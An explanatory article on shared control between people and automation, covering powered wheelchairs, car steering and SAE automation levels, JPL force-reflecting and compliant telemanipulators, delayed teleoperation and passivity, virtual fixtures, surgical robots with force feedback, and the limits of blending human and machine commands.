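# Shared control between people and automation in vehicles, wheelchairs and remote arms

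## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share control?

In shared control, a person and an automated controller act on the same task at the same time, and both affect how a machine moves. Engineers use it in remote robot arms, surgical robots, powered wheelchairs and cars.

In a simple case, the user of a powered wheelchair wants to go through a doorway and pushes the joystick forward, but a few degrees too far to the left, so the chair would clip the door frame. Sensors on the chair have detected the opening, and a computer has calculated a heading through the middle of it. The motors receive a heading between the user's and the computer's, and the chair clears the frame.

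Every shared control system has the parts in this scene. The joystick deflection is the human command, and the computed heading is the machine command. Arbitration is the rule for how much each counts in the final command. Here it might be a weighted average of the two headings. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) describes arbitration as a structured negotiation under time pressure. The last part is feedback to the person, who notices the chair turning a little further right than they steered. With an ordinary joystick that feedback comes late, because the user learns of the correction only once the chair has begun to turn.

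### Two definitions, forty years apart

The early definition comes from work on underwater robots, in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to divide a job. In shared control, "both human and computer are active at the same time". In traded control, "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is". A computer that shares control can extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or relieve them of part of the load. A computer that trades control either backs the person up or replaces them.

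The meaning of "shared control" changed as the phrase spread. Sheridan later used it for a person who supervises some variables and directly controls others. Inagaki, another researcher on human–machine systems, also included partitioning, in which the driver steers while the automation works the pedals. Endsley and Kaber emphasized shared execution. In their definition, the person and computer both generate options, the person alone chooses between them, and the two carry out the chosen action together. A driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed is sharing control under Inagaki's definition, but under the 1978 wording that depends on whether steering and speed are one task or two. According to Marcano and colleagues, most researchers now leave partitioning out.

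Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) aimed to clear up confusion about what counts as shared control in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*. They worked in car steering, robotic surgery, brain-controlled wheelchairs and the learning of motor skills, and at their annual workshops they found so much confusion that designers in one field could hardly use results from another. In the database of the engineering society IEEE, they found 348 publications containing the phrase "shared control" for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. They define shared control as people and robots interacting "congruently in a perception-action cycle" to perform a dynamic task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances.

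In this definition, "congruently" means that both parties act continuously and on the same specific task, which excludes taking turns. A perception-action cycle is a loop of sensing and acting, which excludes a lane-departure buzzer because it warns the driver but does not steer. The condition that either party could do the task alone excludes electronic stability control when it works faster than any driver could.

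That last condition fits wheelchairs poorly, since many people need a smart chair precisely because they cannot steer reliably through a doorway on their own. Abbink and colleagues still count intelligent wheelchairs, along with exoskeletons and robotic prostheses, so "ideal circumstances" must include the user having a steadier hand or a clearer signal than they actually have. For most purposes, the core of the 1978 definition is enough: the person and the automation work on the same task at the same time, and both inputs reach the machine. The 2018 paper usefully adds that each party should perceive directly how the other is altering its intent, without waiting for the vehicle's motion to reveal it. The wheelchair with the ordinary joystick does not meet that requirement.

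### Trading and supervising

In traded control, the person and the automation take turns. A wheelchair user might drive up to a door, press a button to let the chair drive itself through, and then use the joystick again. Engineers call the passing of control a handover, or a takeover when the person must take control.

In cars, the technical difference between trading and sharing control can be small. Adaptive cruise control is an example of trading, because the driver can take their foot off the pedal while the system keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead. Abbink and colleagues compare it with a haptic (touch-based) gas pedal, which is an example of sharing. This pedal pushes back harder against the foot as the gap closes, but the driver still sets the speed. Both systems have the same purpose and can use the same sensor data, and they differ only in how they connect to the driver.

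In supervisory control, the person gives high-level commands and the machine works out how to carry them out. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, explains that they modelled it on a manager who gives a member of staff general directives and receives summaries in return. Its example is the Mars rovers. A signal delay of several minutes makes steering by joystick impractical, so operators set the goal of a movement and the rover reaches it using its own sensors. The wheelchair equivalent would be choosing "kitchen" from a menu.

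Niemeyer and colleagues arrange these schemes on a spectrum from direct control, which has no automated help, to supervisory control, with shared control in between. Practical systems often contain parts of all three. A wheelchair could accept a destination from a menu, drive down the corridor by itself and share the steering with its user at the doorway. Abbink and colleagues (2018) account for such cases by splitting a job like driving into levels: planning, choosing manoeuvres such as a lane change, steering from moment to moment, and muscular or mechanical execution. A designer can share control at one level and trade it at another, so whether a person and a machine are sharing control depends on which task is meant.

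### Mixing signals and coupling forces

There are two basic ways to combine a person's input and a computer's into one motion. In the first, called input mixing, the person gives a command by hand and the computer then combines it with its own, as in the doorway example. Some experimental systems for heart surgery also do this. Sensors track the heartbeat, the robot adds that movement to the surgeon's commands, and the surgeon works on an image of a heart that appears to stand still. In a car, input mixing requires steer-by-wire or a similar mechanism, so that the computer can set the road wheels to a different angle from the one the driver has chosen.

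In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both exert forces on one control interface, whose position remains the direct input to the machine (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011, *Haptic shared control*). In a car, for example, their combined forces move the steering wheel and the wheel's position steers the car, with no software blending their commands afterwards.

The two forms differ in where control authority lies, meaning how far each party can determine what the machine does, including against the other's input. In a haptic system, authority depends largely on stiffness. A motor pulls the steering wheel towards the angle the automation has computed, as a spring would, and the stiffness is how much the torque grows with each degree away from that angle. For example, if the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away, a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree produces a torque of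 1 newton-metre, which is easy to resist. A stiffness of 2 newton-metres per degree produces 20 newton-metres, which few drivers would want to resist for long. The designer can choose any stiffness from zero, which gives the driver full manual control, to a level nobody can overcome, which makes the car in effect automatic.

A gas pedal does not behave this way, because its spring only pushes up. If the pedal could not move, the driver would be unable to accelerate, and the automation would not gain a way to do so.

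Researchers who drew on horse riding to design automated vehicles had the same range of authority in mind. A rider can enforce a course with a tight rein, or can loosen the rein and let the horse find most of the path, though the rider still feels what the horse is doing.

With input mixing, the arbitration rule determines who has authority. Abbink and colleagues argue that this form inherently gives the robot the final say over steering, whereas a driver with a haptic wheel can always overpower the motor, provided the designer keeps its forces below human strength. "Inherently" is a little strong, because a designer can write a mixing rule that yields whenever the driver steers hard, and a haptic system can have a motor too powerful for anyone to overcome. But a driver who relies on a mixing rule has to trust the software to yield and cannot feel in advance whether it will. With a haptic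 wheel, the driver feels the disagreement as a force in the hands and can respond with muscles and reflexes. Under input mixing, the driver has to infer it from the way the car moves, and any change in the mixing weights also changes how the tyres respond to the driver's hands, which may take considerable time to adapt to.

Force coupling requires a user who can push back. People with little or no voluntary muscle activity cannot, so brain-controlled wheelchairs combine the user's signals with the automation's and give feedback by screen, sound or vibration.

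A third pattern, the safety filter, passes the person's command through unchanged unless it would break a safety limit, and then alters it as little as possible. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses earlier versions, calling them minimal intervention.

### Where partial automation fits

Car makers and regulators classify systems by the driver's role rather than by how inputs combine. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a vehicle engineering body, defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the system continuously handles both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, describes the driver's role at this level as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the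 system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request.

According to Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*, a person using Level 2 features is driving even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. The SAE standard is consistent with this, since its levels describe the role the design expects of each party, not what each party actually does. A driver who neglects that role by not watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

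A level is therefore a poor guide to whether control is shared. Marcano and colleagues judge that most advanced commercial systems trade control, meaning that the automation steers until the driver takes over or the system hands back. The standard also leaves out automatic emergency braking and some lane-keeping aids because they intervene only for moments, although a driver may well feel the system sharing the controls. Car makers are meanwhile extending supervised driving from motorways to whole journeys. In October, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Stellantis and the software company Wayve had demonstrated supervised hands-free driving from door to door in prototypes of a small Fiat and a Maserati. A month later, Walford reported that Mercedes-Benz would open early access to a point-to-point assistance system in some Californian cities in December.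 In these hands-free cars the automation steers, but the driver is still responsible for catching its mistakes.

### Why share at all?

The first reason to share control is that people have limits. Their hands tremble, their attention lapses, and some people cannot move a joystick precisely. Machines have limits too, and these change with the situation. Adaptive cruise control can lose the car ahead in a sharp bend or at a roundabout, and it tracks less well in bad weather. Sharing control is like two people carrying a table through a house, one walking forwards and the other backwards. Each sees something the other cannot, and neither could carry the table alone.

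Neither kind of limit fully explains why the person should stay active the whole time. Abbink (2014), in the lecture slides *Shared Control*, states the objection as "Roseborough's Dilemma": if the machine's guidance is always correct, why have a human in the loop? For cars, the usual answer is that the guidance is sometimes wrong, and nobody can list beforehand every situation in which it will fail. A driver who can feel the automation's steering through the wheel should notice trouble sooner than one who has been looking elsewhere. This is plausible, but Abbink and colleagues, who hold this view, conceded in 2018 that solid evidence for it was lacking. Researchers, themselves included, had mostly tested shared control in the conditions it was designed for, where its weaknesses do not show. Whether sharing the driving is safer than handing it over remains in dispute.

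For wheelchairs, the dilemma has another answer, which would hold even if the automation were perfect. The purpose of a wheelchair is to let its user go where they like when they like. A chair that takes over every movement removes part of what the user wanted from it, even though it would often be faster and more efficient.

When a person and a machine are both actively controlling a device, they can disagree. For example, a lane-keeping system pulls towards the middle of the lane while the driver is trying to leave it. Both are working correctly, but their goals are incompatible. Abbink and colleagues report that some participants in experiments with haptic guidance complained of fighting the system, and the measured forces on the controls showed occasional peaks consistent with those complaints. When the user's and the machine's signals are mixed, the user instead pushes the joystick further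 and further over to cancel a correction they didn't ask for.

Designers can make such conflicts rarer by modelling the automation on how people steer, so that the machine's path is close to the one the person would have chosen. They cannot eliminate these conflicts, because the difference between two commands is not enough to identify its cause. At the doorway, the same few degrees of difference could arise because the user's hand slipped, because a sensor missed a glass door, or because the user was heading for the light switch beside the doorway.

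## How did force feedback and local compliance make remote arms workable?

A telemanipulator is a robot arm that an operator moves from a distance through a hand controller. Telemanipulators were first used to handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz, who worked in nuclear research, built arms with several motors controlled by on–off switches. These arms were slow and awkward, and the operator could not feel what they were touching. Goertz then joined pairs of matching arms with gears, linkages and cables. The operator moved one arm, the master, with natural hand motions, and the other, the slave, copied them on the far side of the wall. Niemeyer and colleagues describe how contact forces and vibrations travelled back through the same linkage to the operator's hand.

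A mechanical linkage limits the distance between the arms and requires both to have the same joints. Goertz soon moved to electrical coupling. Engineers then had to design force reflection, which sends contact forces back to the operator's hand. In the usual industrial arrangement, the controller compared the joint positions of the two arms and drove the master arm's motors in proportion to the difference. If the slave arm ran into a wall and fell behind, the operator felt resistance.

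### A hand controller for any arm

In the late 1980s NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built a system in which the master no longer had to resemble the slave. Szakaly, Kim and Bejczy describe it in *Force-Reflective Teleoperated System with Shared and Compliant Control Capabilities*. The operator held a general-purpose hand controller with six axes, three for movement and three for rotation. The slave was a PUMA 560, an industrial robot arm with a different build. Computers converted the operator's hand movements into movements of the robot's hand a thousand times a second. A sensor at the robot's wrist measured forces and torques on all six axes, so the operator could feel the measured contact force and not just the lag between the two arms.

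The operator could also choose an axis from a menu and freeze the hand controller's output on it. Moving the hand along that axis then had no effect, and a program using force or proximity sensors moved the arm along it instead. For example, the operator could push a peg into a tight hole while the computer controlled the peg's tilt, aiming for zero torque. When the rim of the hole twisted the peg, the arm turned to relieve the twist, and the peg lined up. On another axis, the computer could aim for a constant force, for example to keep a tool pressed against a panel.

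Dividing a job by axis is like steering while cruise control holds the speed, which most researchers no longer count as shared control. Inserting a peg is a better candidate, because pushing and aligning are parts of one task and neither is much use unless both happen at once. Hayati and Venkataraman (1992), in *Bilevel Shared Control for Teleoperators*, patented a more general scheme at JPL, in which matrices of weights set how much the operator's and the computer's signals contribute on each axis. Freezing an axis means giving the operator a weight of zero and the computer a weight of one.

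### What operators gained from feeling contact

Hannaford and Wood, in *Performance Evaluation of a 6 Axis High Fidelity Generalized Force Reflecting Teleoperator*, tested the JPL system with five students who were not robotics specialists and had two to four hours of practice. The students operated it from a separate room, using three television views of the task. They swapped blocks attached to a board with Velcro, put a peg into holes of different tightness, and plugged and unplugged electrical connectors. They did these tasks under position control without any feeling of contact, with force reflection, and with their bare hands for comparison.

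Averaged over these tasks, force reflection cut completion time from 92 to 63 seconds and errors from 3.0 to 1.1 per repetition. The largest effect was on how hard the arm pushed. Hannaford and Wood measured this by squaring each force reading and adding up the squares over time, which gives a brief hard shove more weight than a long gentle push. Force reflection cut that total by a factor of seven. People using their bare hands took only 14 seconds, so even with a good remote arm the work took more than four times as long.

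In the peg task, inserting the peg took 11 seconds with force reflection and 31 without, and pulling it out took 10 seconds with and 35 without. Moving it through free space took 32 seconds either way. Practice could have produced some of the improvement, because every operator finished all repetitions in one mode before starting the next. But practice should have made the free movements faster too, and their times did not change.

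Force reflection did not speed up every task. Connector times hardly changed, and the Velcro blocks took longer, 83 seconds compared with 72 without it, although operators used less force on both. Operators may push more carefully when they can feel how hard they are pushing. A fuller JPL report on the trials, *Performance evaluation of a six-axis generalized force-reflecting teleoperator*, also covers shared control, in which the arm adjusted its own orientation to relieve torques while the operator controlled its movement in space. Performance improved on every measure from position control to force reflection, and again from force reflection to shared control.

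### Why force reflection becomes unstable

The JPL operators could feel only a small part of the contact force. When engineers increased the force reflection, the arm began to oscillate. Kim explains why with a simple model in *Force reflection with compliance control*, a patent from the same laboratory.

The operator's hand moves the robot, the robot presses on an object, the contact force comes back to the hand, and the hand gives way a little, which moves the robot again. Going once round this loop multiplies a small disturbance by

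loop gain = position scale × reflection gain × stiffness × hand compliance

The position scale is how far the robot moves for each inch of hand movement. The reflection gain is the fraction of the contact force that reaches the operator. Stiffness is how many pounds of contact force build up for each inch the commanded position goes past the object's surface, and it depends on both the arm and the object. Hand compliance is how many inches the operator's hand is pushed back for each pound of force on it.

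Kim measured a stiffness of 25 pounds per inch and assumed a hand compliance of 0.4 inches per pound. If the robot is resting against a panel at a position scale of 1 and the operator's hand drifts forward by a tenth of an inch, the contact force rises by 2.5 pounds. If the hand controller reflected all of that force, the operator's hand would give way by an inch, a correction ten times as large as the drift.

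Delays make this problem worse. The arm cannot follow movements much faster than about 3 to 6 cycles per second (hertz), and the hand on the controller responds well only below a limit of 1 to 3 hertz, so corrections arrive late. At some frequency the delay reaches half a cycle, and a force that should have opposed the movement adds to it instead. If the loop gain is still above 1 at that frequency, each swing is larger than the last and the arm hammers against the panel.

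Kim's rule of thumb is to keep the loop gain for slow movements from going much above 1. With the numbers above, the loop gain is 1 × reflection gain × 25 × 0.4, or ten times the reflection gain, so the reflection gain cannot be much more than 1/10. At that gain, a contact force of 10 pounds feels like 1 pound. The model is rough, but its limit matches the one JPL had found in practice.

The permissible reflection gain depends partly on the operator's grip. A firm grip has a compliance of 0.1 to 0.2 inches per pound, which would allow a gain between 1/5 and 2/5. A loose grip has a compliance of 1 to 2 inches per pound, which lowers the limit to between 1/25 and 1/50. An operator who relaxes their hand can therefore set off an oscillation at a gain that was safe with a firm grip. Halving the position scale doubles the permissible gain, but the operator then has to move twice as far to do the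 same work.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally. Force reflection based on the position difference between master and slave is very stable, but the operator also feels the friction and inertia of the slave arm. Reflecting force-sensor readings instead gives a clearer sense of the object but is less stable, especially when the slave arm touches something hard.

### Letting the arm yield

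The formula suggests another remedy, which is to make the arm less stiff. In shared compliant control, the operator commands a position while a local loop on the robot yields to contact forces. The wrist sensor measures the contact force. A low-pass filter removes its fast variations and keeps the slow ones. The computer multiplies the result by a gain, in inches per pound, and subtracts it from the position the operator has asked for:

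position sent to the arm = operator's command − compliance gain × filtered force

In free space the force is zero and the arm goes where the operator sends it. If the operator misjudges the distance to a panel and commands a position half an inch behind its surface, a stiff arm with the numbers above would push with 12.5 pounds. With a compliance gain of a quarter of an inch per pound, the arm backs off until the force is about 2 pounds. The operator and the automation together determine where the arm ends up, and the force stays low without the operator having to react.

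The filter makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper beside it. If K is the compliance gain, T is the time constant of the filter (roughly, how slowly it responds) and x is how far the arm has yielded, a contact force F satisfies

F = x/K + (T/K) × (rate of change of x)

The first term acts as a spring, which becomes softer as K grows. The second acts as a damper, which resists fast movement and lets the arm settle without bouncing. Szakaly and colleagues found that both are necessary. Without the filter, the arm behaved like a spring with no damping and was unstable. When they replaced the filter with an integrator, which adds up the force over time, the arm behaved like a damper with no spring, so nothing returned it to its normal position after a contact. After a few tasks it reached the end of its range and stopped yielding in that direction.

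A softer arm also has to respond more slowly. At a compliance of 1/16 of an inch per pound, Kim could let the filter pass variations of up to 3.4 hertz. At half an inch per pound, the limit was 0.4 hertz, and a faster filter made the arm unstable. Making the arm yield in rotation as well as translation roughly halved these limits. A sudden knock can therefore be over before a very soft arm begins to yield.

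### Strong reflection from a soft arm

When JPL simply added compliance to the existing force reflection, the limit on reflection hardly changed. A compliance of a quarter of an inch per pound lowers the effective stiffness from 25 to about 4 pounds per inch, which according to the formula should permit much stronger reflection. But the arm is soft only for the slow forces that pass through the filter. It is as stiff as before for fast forces, which the hand controller was still reflecting at full strength.

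Kim's solution was to stop sending the sensor reading to the operator. The hand controller instead pushed back in proportion to the position error, the distance between where the operator had told the arm to go and where it was. Because a compliant arm yields in proportion to the filtered contact force, this distance is itself a measure of the force, with the fast variations already removed. The reflection gain is the compliance multiplied by the push per inch of error. At 4 pounds per inch of error and a compliance of a quarter of an inch per pound, for example, the operator feels the whole contact force. Kim measured these limits:

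| Arm compliance (inches per pound) | Fastest stable filter (hertz) | Highest stable reflection gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stiff arm) | – | about 0.1 |
| 1/16 | 3.4 | 0.375 |
| 1/8 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The softest setting in the table allowed force reflection about fifteen times as strong as the stiff arm did. This was more than the formula's prediction of about 0.6 for that setting, and Kim could not fully explain the difference. Beyond the limit, the arm abruptly began to oscillate.

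The operator gets stronger feedback but less detail. A filter that passes variations up to 0.8 hertz conveys a steady push but blurs the click of a part snapping into place. Operators described the feedback as sluggish. They also felt a false resistance whenever they moved the controller faster than the arm could follow, because the lag also creates a position error.

Kim compared eight control modes with three operators and a peg that had a hundredth of an inch of clearance. Completion times were similar in all the modes where the hand controller set the arm's position, but adding compliance, force reflection or both greatly reduced the contact forces. Schemes that combined the two performed best, and compliance alone did better than the old force reflection at a gain of 1/10. Some operators found a reflection gain of 1/4 more comfortable than 1/2, although they used less force at 1/2.

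The earlier experiment had only three operators, but a later one pointed the same way. In *Performance Experiments with Alternative Advanced Teleoperator Control Modes*, Das, Zak and colleagues had seven people remove and replace a screw on a mock-up of the Solar Maximum satellite, which astronauts had repaired by hand in 1984. With position-error reflection and a compliant arm, they took 58 seconds on average and pressed with 3.0 pounds during contact. The figures were 67 seconds and 6.3 pounds with compliance alone, 71 seconds and 7.8 pounds with ordinary force reflection, and 75 seconds and 10.4 pounds with neither. Rate control, in which the position of the hand controller sets the arm's speed, was worse, taking 144 seconds without force reflection or compliance.

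The operators' ratings did not quite match these results. They liked the combined scheme best, but they rated ordinary force reflection slightly above compliance alone, 6.7 against 6.1 out of 9, although compliance had kept the forces lower. Das and colleagues suggest that a compliant arm takes some control away from the operator, because it moves by itself on contact, and that people may prefer to feel in control even when they perform worse. This is only a suggestion, because there were seven operators and the difference was small, but people show the same preference with wheelchairs and cars.

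### Working through a delay

JPL wanted people on the ground to repair satellites, and the signals would have to pass through relay satellites in high orbit. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay* puts the round-trip delay at half a second to two seconds, which it describes as too long for direct force reflection.

Delay is harmful for the same reason a slow arm is. If the operator's hand moves back and forth once a second, a half-second delay means the reflected force arrives after the hand has reversed and pushes it further in the direction it is going. Szakaly and colleagues put the delay limit for a conventional force-reflecting arm at about half a second. Local compliance largely avoids the problem because the sensor, filter and arm are all at the remote end. The arm yields as soon as it touches something, even though the operator's command may be several seconds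 old.

To test this, the JPL engineers put a device between the two halves of the system that could delay signals by up to 8 seconds. With a compliant arm and no force reflection, an operator could complete a peg-in-hole task even at the longest delay, which was impossible without compliance. The task took half a minute to a minute with no delay, 3 minutes with a 4-second delay and 7 minutes with an 8-second delay. Both delayed times are around 50 times the delay, as one would expect if the operator makes a small movement, waits to see the result and then makes the next.

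*Force-reflection and shared compliant control in operating telemanipulators with time delay* (Kim, Hannaford and Bejczy, 1992) followed this demonstration with a systematic experiment. Six operators did high-precision peg-in-hole tasks at delays from 2 to 4,096 milliseconds, using either force reflection or shared compliant control. Completion time and squared force both rose with delay, but much more slowly with compliance. At delays above 1 second, the operators could do the task only with compliance. Compliance also helped without delay, so it does more than replace a force signal that delay has made useless.

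Szakaly and colleagues recommended using force feedback and local compliance together when the delay is below about 1 second, because the compliant arm also steadies the force-feedback loop. For longer delays, they recommended compliance alone. Hayati and Venkataraman made a similar distinction. When the delay is long, their system combines the operator's and the computer's movements but leaves control of the forces entirely to the computer at the remote end.

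Two German experiments in orbit show how communication delay affects the control of a remote arm. ROTEX, a robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, and its operators had no force feedback. They worked with a simulation that predicted the arm's motion, and the arm used its own sensors to adjust its movements. ROKVISS, which operated outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct link to the ground with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators could feel contact forces with high fidelity.

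### Guarantees of stability

Kim's formula requires figures for the operator's grip and for whatever the arm touches, and in an unfamiliar place nobody knows the second. From the late 1980s, control theorists looked for a guarantee of stability that did not need these figures, and they found one in passivity. A passive system can give out only energy it has received or stored. Two passive systems joined together form another passive system, and a feedback loop between them is stable. Walls, pegs and panels are passive, and people seem able to keep steady contact with any passive object. If the master, the slave and the link between them are also passive, the whole system should be stable whatever the arm touches.

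A delayed link that simply sends velocity one way and force the other is not passive. When the slave arm hits a wall, the operator feels nothing for the length of the delay and does no work against the hand controller, while the slave is already doing work on the wall. The link therefore delivers energy that the operator did not supply, and this energy can feed an oscillation.

Anderson and Spong showed in 1989 how to make the link passive under a constant delay, and Niemeyer and Slotine developed the idea in 1991 into what they called wave variables. The controller no longer sends velocity v and force F separately. It sends two combinations of them, one in each direction:

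u = (bv + F)/√(2b) and w = (bv − F)/√(2b)

Here b is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The power going into the link, F × v, equals (u² − w²)/2, so each signal carries its own energy. A constant delay of any length keeps some of that energy in transit for longer but cannot add to it. Lee and Spong later achieved the same guarantee without wave variables, by treating the controllers and the link together as one passive system, and tested it in simulation.

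Passivity is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so requiring it can rule out settings that would have worked. It also does not guarantee stability when the arm touches an object with its own source of power, such as a running machine. Local compliance was still needed because the operator feels a wall only after the delay, and by then a stiff arm may have damaged it.

### Virtual fixtures

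Compliance corrects the operator after contact, but virtual fixtures can do so before it. These are surfaces, tubes or paths defined in software that the operator feels through the hand controller. Niemeyer and colleagues borrow a comparison with a ruler, which lets a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. A fixture can keep the arm out of a region, like a wall, or guide it along a path, like a groove. Unlike a metal jig, a virtual fixture lets the designer move it or change how firmly it resists. French nuclear engineers used such software jigs with their MA 23 manipulator decades before comparable guidance forces reached the steering wheels of cars.

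Fixtures suit delayed systems because the computer at the operator's end can generate the force without waiting for a signal from the arm. With well-chosen fixtures, people have inserted pegs at a delay of 450 milliseconds with no measurable loss of performance. But the computer needs accurate positions for the objects in the workspace. If the workpiece has shifted since someone measured it, the groove leads to the wrong place, and the operator has to push against it to do the job correctly. A fixed groove also works only if the operator's goal is known in advance, so later robot arms infer the goal from the person's movements.

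### Force feedback reaches the operating theatre

Surgical robots succeeded without force reflection. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a ZEUS robot, relying on vision alone. Intuitive has sold the da Vinci robot since 1999, but its first model with force feedback was the da Vinci 5, which US regulators cleared in March 2024, according to Medical Device Network. Sensors in the instruments measure forces such as pushing and pulling on tissue, and the surgeon feels them through the hand controls.

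As at JPL, the clearest effect in early results is on how hard people push. Intuitive reports reductions in force on tissue of up to 43 per cent in tests on tissue models, regardless of the surgeon's experience. The effect appears to be smaller in real operations. Ohio State University describes a study of 444 chest operations with force feedback instruments, led by its surgeon Peter Kneuertz, in which higher sensitivity settings were associated with a 20 per cent lower average force. The study used records of ordinary operations, so surgeons who preferred a high setting may also have been gentler to begin with.

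Lower force is useful only if it helps patients, and whether they recover better is harder to establish. FDA clearance does not establish that they do. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists a decision of 11 March 2026 that a set of da Vinci force feedback instruments is "substantially equivalent", meaning comparable to a device already on the market. UroToday's *AUA 2026* (2026) covers a study of recovery after the first 62 prostate removals that one surgeon performed with the da Vinci 5. *A Study to Understand the Utility of the Force Feedback Instruments*, which Intuitive sponsors, planned to follow 200 patients and was still recruiting in February 2026. Because it is observational, the effect of the instruments will be hard to separate from that of the surgeons, as in the chest study.

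Force feedback by itself is not shared control, because the surgeon feels more but still makes every movement, and no second controller alters the command. Robots in orthopaedic surgery go further, using haptic guidance to keep the surgeon closer to the plan made before the operation. Bone suits this approach because it keeps the shape it had in the scan. Soft tissue moves and deforms as soon as an instrument touches it, so a virtual wall placed correctly at the start of an operation may be in the wrong place a minute later.

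## How are two commands combined into one, and when does averaging fail?

The compliant arms at JPL combined an operator's position command with a correction from a force sensor. In many later systems the computer works out a complete command of its own, such as a speed and heading for a wheelchair, and then has to merge it with the command from the joystick. The usual method is linear blending, a weighted average of the two:

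final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × machine command

The weight α lies between 0, where the person has full control, and 1, where the machine does. If the wheelchair user at the doorway steers 8 degrees left and the computer's heading is straight ahead, the chair heads 6 degrees left when α is 0.25 and 2 degrees left when it is 0.75.

Trautman's *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) called this formula a de facto standard. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies it to robot training. When a person corrects a robot that is learning a task, the robot carries out a blend of the correction and its own action, then learns from the result.

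### Setting the weight

The simplest way to combine two commands is to average them with a fixed weight. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that averages the operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program. Its designers chose a weight of 0.5 heuristically, so the program's commands count as much in an empty hall as beside a wall.

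Many wheelchair designers instead let the weight depend on the distance to obstacles. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, used

α = e^(−C × clearance)

where clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the planned path, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and C is a constant that the designer tunes. If C is 5, for example, the machine's weight is below 0.01 at full clearance, 0.61 at a tenth of it and 1 when there is none left.

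A third rule depends on how sure the machine is of the person's goal. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) measured this confidence for a robot arm reaching for objects on a table. Their formula was 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the hand to the object the robot thinks the user wants, and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 centimetres from that object.

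The weight can also depend on how closely the operator and the planner agree. Guler and colleagues reduce α as the hand position the operator asks for moves away from the one the planner proposes. The operator can then reduce unwanted help by steering away from the planner's position. But a large difference may also mean that the operator has made a large mistake, and the rule then cuts help when the operator most needs it.

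### One formula for many systems

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed "policy blending" as a common description of systems that engineers had built separately. A policy here is a rule that turns a situation into an action. In their account, the user's input supplies one action, the robot's policy supplies another, and an arbitration function sets α according to the situation.

Many older methods fit this description. A virtual fixture blends the operator's movement with its projection onto the guide path, and α corresponds to the fixture's stiffness. A program that pushes a robot away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α. JPL's division of a job by axis is a blend in which α is 1 on the computer's axes and 0 on the operator's.

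Switching is the special case in which α is always either 0 or 1. Some robot arms follow the operator until the hand is close to an object and then complete the grasp themselves, so α jumps from 0 to 1 at a set distance. Oh and colleagues also describe switching as blending with a step function. The formula therefore covers traded control too, where the person and the machine take turns, although this feels different to the person from steering together.

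The common description also helped explain a conflict between earlier experiments. You and Hauser had found that users preferred full autonomy for a complicated movement, but D.-J. Kim and colleagues (a different Kim from the JPL engineer) had found that users preferred manual control for grasping. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that users' preferences depended on the difficulty of the task. They asked eight students to control a robot arm with their own body movements and pick up the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

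When the task was hard and the robot had the right object, every student was faster with aggressive help. When the robot had the wrong object, timid help was better on both easy and hard tasks, and the wrong guess added 30 seconds on average. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong less than 16 per cent of the time. When the task was easy and the guess was correct, students were split on which mode they preferred. Some chose timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. These results fit Dragan and Srinivasa's explanation of the earlier conflict, but with so few participants the combined effect of difficulty, correctness and aggressiveness was not statistically significant.

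They also proved that blending does not trap the user. If the machine pushes in exactly the opposite direction to the user and k times as hard, the two commands cancel when α is 1/(k + 1), or 0.5 when they are equally strong. The user can then get the robot moving again by pushing in another direction, unless the machine opposes every possible input with exactly the cancelling weight. The proof does not guarantee that the movement is safe.

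Policy blending can describe almost any way of combining the two commands, since some value of the weight α produces any heading between the person's and the machine's. Engineers can use it to compare systems, but they still have to find out which α is good.

### Two safe commands and one collision

Suppose there is a pillar directly ahead of the wheelchair, with room to pass on either side. The user steers 20 degrees to the left, which would clear it. The planner has chosen 20 degrees to the right, which would also clear it. If left counts as negative and α is 0.5, the final heading is

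0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × (+20°) = 0°

and the chair drives straight into the pillar.

Changing the weight only partly helps. If the pillar blocks all headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the chair hits it at any α between 0.25 and 0.75. With an α of 0.2 the chair passes on the left, but at 12 degrees instead of the user's 20, so the assistance brings it closer to the pillar. With an α of 0.8 it passes on the right, which overrides the user's good decision to go left. A weight that rises smoothly as the chair approaches can be even worse, because if neither command changes, the heading swings from left to right across the pillar.

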